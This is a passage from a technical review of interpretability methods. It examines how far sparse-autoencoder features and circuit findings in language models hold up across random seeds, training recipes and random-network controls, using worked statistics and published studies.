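Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a similar test from a real network. They used the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, where researchers already know much of the circuit. They described each prompt by the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the names appear. With these labels they calculated a supervised dictionary, whose features correspond to the labels by construction. They then compared SAEs with it in three tests:

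- Does the model still perform the task when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations, and does it fail when only the residual is left?
- How many features must one swap to make the model behave as if the prompt contained a different name?
- Do individual features fire on prompts that share a recognisable property?

The second test doesn't require anyone to interpret the features, so an SAE can pass even if it divides the information differently from the supervised dictionary. Researchers compare each edit's effect with that of replacing the whole activation. They also track the size of the edit, because an edit that changes nearly everything would succeed trivially.

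The SAEs learned interpretable features for the task, but they controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on task prompts needed fewer swaps than those trained on general web text, so the training text affected how well the features separated the relevant information.

This comparison is especially useful when an SAE seems to show that a concept is absent. The supervised dictionary had shown that the network represents and uses all three properties. But when two properties were present in the same activations, the SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if it was only slightly larger. They also split binary concepts into many features without a clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both problems on artificial data, which suggests that they are not specific to this task. However, the method depends on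 people choosing the right labels, and for most behaviors nobody knows them.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. It had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against many random networks. If T measures how well the explanation fits the real network, and T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>B</sub> are the results for B random ones, the p-value is

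$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them fit at least as well as the real network, the p-value is 31/101, or about 0.31.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. The useful thing to measure is how much the trained network adds.

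Another experiment measured how much the trained layers add to what probes can recover about geography. Probes on Pythia-160M's raw embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places. In versions that kept the trained embeddings but randomised the layers, probes on the final layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the embeddings, and at the final layer the gap between the trained network and the randomised versions was about 25 times the spread among those versions. This is very strong statistical evidence that the trained layers add something, but most of what the probes recovered was already present in the embeddings. Because the embeddings were also trained, this control isolates what the layers contribute, not what the whole network learned.

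Running the test on an SAE would take more compute than running it on a probe. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, each with its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per SAE, so 20 SAEs would take 240 hours on one GPU for a single layer. The paper suggests comparisons that need less compute, such as randomly rotating the activations, but rotation would be of little use for an SAE. An SAE with its weights rotated in the same way would have the same feature activations and the same loss.

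The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can all pass it. In its smallest example, two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 while the network outputs 1. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both.

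The paper argues that the evidence must single out one algorithm, even if some researchers are right that a network implements only one and that better methods will find it. It adds that many of the improvements proposed so far are statistical remedies. Choosing the simplest explanation, as others would, can't decide between A and B. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from this requirement. It doesn't claim to have solved the problem for large networks, where researchers rarely know in advance which interventions would separate the competing explanations.

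## How can a study tell a property of the network from a property of the recipe?

Comparing a trained network with random ones shows whether a finding depends on training at all, but the recipe can still distort a finding that passes this test. To measure the distortion, researchers have to retrain the tool, and what they learn depends on what they change. Suppose a study measures how well an SAE's best feature detects some concept. The result from recipe r and seed s is

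$$y_{rs}=\theta+c+b_r+e_{rs}$$

Here θ is the value that an undistorted tool would give, if there is one. The scatter e<sub>rs</sub> changes with the seed, b<sub>r</sub> is the bias of recipe r, and c is any bias that all the recipes in the study share. Repeating a run with new seeds averages out the scatter but not the biases. Changing the recipe exposes b<sub>r</sub>, but c can't be detected within the study.

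If the recipe biases are independent with typical size σ<sub>b</sub>, and the scatter has typical size σ<sub>e</sub>, then R recipes with S seeds each give a typical error, leaving out c, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RS}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for bias between recipes (σ<sub>b</sub>) and 3 for scatter between seeds (σ<sub>e</sub>). With a hundred seeds of one recipe, the typical error is 10, but a researcher would estimate it as 0.3 from the spread of the results. Nine runs give a smaller error if they cover several recipes: 5.9 for three recipes with three seeds each, and 3.5 for nine recipes with one seed each. With only one seed per recipe, though, a researcher couldn't tell scatter from bias.

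Artificial data can reveal a bias shared across training runs. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs with ten seeds on activations built from 100 known directions, some much more common than others. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but 0.48 to the true directions. If the runs had made independent errors, the dictionaries should have been less similar to one another than to the true directions. The runs evidently shared some errors, perhaps by using several features for the same common directions.

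### What repeated seeds can establish

Let p be the chance that a feature reappears when only the seed changes. If it reappears in all n further runs, the 95% lower bound on p is the value at which n successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Result | 95% lower bound on the reappearance rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 further runs | 0.37 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.72 |
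| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

A feature that appears in three out of three runs could still be one that most runs would miss. By the same arithmetic, a feature missing from three further runs could still appear in up to 63% of runs.

Evidence from three seeds is even weaker when a study searches a whole dictionary. If 1,000 features each have an even chance of reappearing in each run, about 125 of them will return in all three. Most features return in nearly every run or almost none, so using three seeds mainly mislabels the ones in between. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* may show this mislabelling. When its "stable" labels came from more than three seeds, crowding alone picked out the stable feature of a pair 86% of the time instead of 81%. Some uncertainty remains even with the 95 further runs of Gerasimov and colleagues. A feature that returned in 91 of them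 just met their standard for stability, but the lower bound on its chance of returning is about 0.91.

Seed stability depends partly on the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same recipe to GPT-2 with random weights, most features did not reappear across seeds, although descriptions of them could still score well. But p also depends on settings such as k, so it is a property of the network and the recipe together.

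### Four combinations

A finding may or may not hold across seeds, and may or may not hold across recipes, which gives the four cases below. Three come from Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of a Llama and a Qwen model, described earlier, which changed the recipe modestly by varying the size of the reserved part of the dictionary. The other comes from *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024), which used artificial activations with 512 known directions.

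| Across seeds | Across recipes | Case | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Probably reflects the network, unless the recipes share a bias |
| Stable | Unstable | Features that two SAEs shared but that matched no true direction | One recipe creates the finding or the other misses it |
| Unstable | Stable | Llama feature for American exceptionalism, found with two of three seeds | Probably real, but one run can miss it or divide it differently |
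| Unstable | Unstable | Some narrower features for pro-China views | Little support, though the concept may just be rare |

Marks and colleagues found that the more closely a feature in one SAE matched a feature in another, the closer it tended to be to a true direction, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE had a cluster of features that closely resembled features in the other SAE and didn't resemble any true direction. The cluster had about 15 features in some runs and 5 in others, and its features rarely fired, like those in the ultra-rare cluster described earlier. It disappeared when the researchers restarted runs that had too many inactive features and added a penalty for disagreement between SAEs. Someone who compared two seeds without knowing the true directions would have accepted these features as real.

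The cluster could simply be the result of setting k too high. Marks and colleagues' formula for the data gives three active directions per input, but they state 36 in the text and set k to match. If the formula is right, k was twelve times too high, which could have filled the dictionary with surplus features.

When a finding is stable across seeds but not across recipes, the disagreement does not show which recipe produced the misleading result. Settling that question for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders required latent scaling.

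A feature that does not reappear when the tool is retrained may still reflect a property of the network. Song and colleagues warn that preferring consistent features may favor common patterns over rare ones, such as those for minority groups or languages with little text. If individual features do not reappear but the region they span does, a claim about the region may still be sound.

### When do two recipes count as two?

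Recipes with similar biases add less evidence than their number suggests. If the biases of R recipes have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent recipes. With ρ at 0.8, three recipes are worth about 1.15.

TopK and BatchTopK are probably too similar to make a demanding comparison. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 52.2% of features were stable under TopK and 52.3% under BatchTopK, and both rules captured 89.2% of the variance. These figures don't prove that the two rules produce the same features, but a study that used only these two would have tested little beyond one hard limit on active features. Comparing either rule with L1 would have been a stronger test.

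Sharing starting weights can mislead a researcher more than sharing a loss. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with two different collections of text, the Pile and Dolma. When two of their ordered SAEs started from the same weights but used different text, the dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.8, and their features came in nearly the same order. They suspect that the later features hardly moved from where they started. A researcher who changed the text but kept the seed could easily mistake this similarity for a robust finding.

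It helps to vary the loss, the starting weights, the treatment of dead features and the text. Changing them all at once gives a more independent test, but if the results then differ, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible and has to follow up by changing settings one at a time.

Even very different SAE recipes usually minimise squared error and describe activations as sums of fixed directions. Any bias that these shared assumptions create belongs to c. Researchers can expose it only with a method that doesn't make those assumptions, such as a probe trained on labels or an intervention on the network itself.

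### An imaginary study

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a chat model and finds a feature that seems to fire when the user is a child. Before training anything else, the researcher writes down the claim, the test and the results that would count against it. For the test, the researcher takes messages with known authors, picks the single feature that performs best on half of them, and calculates that feature's F1 score on the other half.

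Recipe A, the original, has an L1 penalty, random starting weights and resampling. Recipe B uses TopK with AuxK and starts its features from data points. Recipe C uses JumpReLU with the pre-activation loss, different training text and a dictionary eight times as wide. The researcher trains each with three new seeds:

| Recipe | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
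| B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The standard deviation is about 0.02 across seeds and about 0.15 across recipe means. Running more seeds of recipe A would have kept giving about 0.88, without revealing that the result depends on the recipe.

The researcher then looks for the cause and finds that recipe C has one feature for children asking about homework and another for children talking about games. Together, the two score 0.86. When the researcher trains recipe C at recipe A's width, a single feature scores 0.86, so the wider dictionary had split the concept.

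One control is to randomise the chat model's layers but keep its embeddings. The best feature then scores about 0.60 under every recipe, because certain words indicate that the user is a child. A probe, which doesn't use a dictionary, scores 0.90 on the real model. Removing the probe's direction from the activations stops the model from simplifying its answers for children, but removing other directions with equal variance does not.

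The model represents whether the user is a child and uses this information. The claim that it has one feature for this does not hold, because the number of features depends on the dictionary's width.

### Methods that make runs agree

Some researchers try to remove instability rather than measure it. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tie the directions to cluster centers, as described earlier. Marks and colleagues train several SAEs together and penalize differences between them, a method they call mutual feature regularisation. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) combine eight SAEs into one long feature list, either training them in parallel with different starting weights (bagging) or training each on the residual left by the ones before it (boosting). Wang and colleagues apply the Matryoshka loss to single features instead of groups, which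 fixes the order of the features.

| Method | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | Agreement on the image model DINOv2 rises from 0.54 to 0.93, at almost the same variance explained (89.5% and 89.3%) |
| Mutual regularisation | Recovers more of the true directions in artificial data; reconstruction error on GPT-2 changes by between −18% and +9% |
| Ensembles | Agreement on Gemma 2 2B is 0.63 (bagging) or 0.58 (boosting), against 0.27 for one SAE with as many features |
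| Ordered dictionary | Agreement in artificial data rises from 0.57 to 0.66; on Gemma 2 2B, average agreement is below that of Matryoshka SAEs |

Agreement between runs is easy to impose, since a program that ignored the network and returned the same list every time would get the maximum score of 1. A constraint should therefore get credit only for improving something that it did not fix in advance.

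For archetypal SAEs, the agreement score is weak evidence. The dictionary is

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where C holds 32,000 cluster centers, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. In Fel and colleagues' published code outline, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so feature 5 begins exactly at center 5 whatever the seed. As described earlier, ordinary SAEs agreed even more closely when Brzozowski and Chung gave them a shared start.

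Fel and colleagues' other tests are more informative. They made images by combining four objects from a known set, then checked whether some feature could signal each object's presence. Archetypal SAEs were right 95% of the time on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK and 77% for the clustering method alone, so the cluster centers alone don't explain the gain. The gain is also larger than it looks, because each image contained only four of the 20 possible objects, and always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

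Mutual regularisation trains SAEs to agree with each other, so their agreement no longer provides the evidence it normally would. A fair test would train two separate groups of SAEs and compare features between the groups. Marks and colleagues instead report reconstruction error on GPT-2, which fell from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at k = 6 and rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at k = 30. (They give the improvement at k = 6 as 21% because they divide by the new error.) Their results on artificial data are better evidence, because there they could check the features against the true directions.

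Bagging leaves each SAE unchanged, so it does not make any feature more reproducible. Gadgil and colleagues score a feature by its closest match in any of four other runs. When each run contains eight SAEs, the search covers 32 dictionaries instead of four. A feature with a 10% chance of appearing in any one SAE has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of four, but a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32. Comparing the ensemble with a single SAE of the same total width removes this advantage. However, Gadgil and colleagues gave that SAE about as many active features as the whole boosted ensemble, and having many active features tends to reduce agreement.

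The ordered dictionary has a more convincing result on artificial data, where its average similarity to the true directions was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. If two runs each have a similarity of 0.81 to the truth and their errors are unrelated, their similarity to each other should be about 0.81², or 0.66, which is what Wang and colleagues found. This check is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests the method removed much of the shared bias and left mostly scatter. The data suited the method, since the true directions had a built-in order from common to rare. On Gemma 2 2B, only the earlier features were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs.

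A study could test any of these constraints by applying it to a random network. If runs agreed as closely on the random network as on the trained one, the constraint alone could explain the agreement.

### Stability selection and multiverse analysis

Statisticians have faced similar problems when choosing a few relevant variables from a long list. In stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, researchers repeat the choice on many random halves of the data and keep the variables chosen in at least a fraction π of them. If each repeat chooses q of v variables on average, the expected number of false ones is at most

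$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,v}$$

With 1,000 variables, 20 chosen each time and π at 0.9, the limit is 0.5.

Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance rate is similar, but this guarantee does not apply to it. Their runs vary the starting weights and not the data, and an SAE learns its features instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The guarantee also assumes that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be chosen. A biased recipe breaks this assumption because it tends to produce the same false features each time.

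Multiverse analysis deals with bias more directly. Researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results, a method Steegen and colleagues proposed in psychology. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied it to the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. The study varied seven choices, all from published code: how to score links, how to disable parts, how to corrupt prompts, how to evaluate the circuit, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Mahale set the plan and the criteria before running the main experiment.

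The main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two versions of the analysis give different statements. If n<sub>c</sub> of N versions give statement c, it is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if six of ten versions point to early layers and four to late ones, F is 0.53. In the real study, 7,561 versions produced a circuit, and F was 0.73. The most common statement, from 41% of versions, described a large circuit mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers.

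Comparing only versions with the same seed lowered the flip rate by 0.0009, while comparing only versions with the same evaluation metric lowered it by 0.14. The seed here selects prompts, not starting weights, but fixing either kind of seed doesn't remove disagreements that come from other choices.

The circuits still contained information about the network. Among circuits with equal numbers of links, the flip rate was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. But two circuits were hardly more likely than chance to get the same prompts right, which suggests that the different circuits were not interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

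The 0.73 is not a pure error rate. More than half of the planned versions produced no circuit that met the threshold, and one evaluation metric accounted for 52% of the versions that did, instead of the intended 25%. As in Miller and colleagues' experiments, versions that disable parts differently may also measure different things. The study covers one task on one small model. Even so, it shows how much a published circuit could depend on its settings, and none of the SAE studies described so far tests a single finding across a comparable grid of settings.

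### When is usefulness enough?

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. For example, a feature can accurately flag dangerous requests in new text even if training with another seed would not have produced it. Song and colleagues, who argue for consistency, accept that inconsistent features can help exploratory work. They add that longer training may be a better use of computation than repeat runs in a one-off project.

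The most reproducible dictionary need not be the most useful, so a study needs separate evidence of usefulness. Gadgil and colleagues deleted 20 gender-related features to stop a classifier from using gender to tell professors from nurses. All three methods they tested helped only slightly. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means doing as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, bagging scored 0.021, the single wide SAE 0.047 and boosting 0.066. Bagging had the highest agreement in their other experiments but did worst here, probably because its dictionary contained so many near-copies of the gender features that deleting 20 left others in place.

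The pragmatic defense covers claims about what one particular SAE can do, such as detecting a concept or steering a model, when researchers test those claims on new data. It no longer applies once someone retrains the SAE, because the new SAE may lack the feature that a working monitor relied on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* makes this point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

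The defense does not apply to claims about how many features a network has, which concepts fine-tuning added, or which features a computation passes through. It is weakest for claims that the network lacks a feature. An auditor who reports that a model has no representation of deception is making a claim about the network, which an SAE's good performance on other tasks cannot support.
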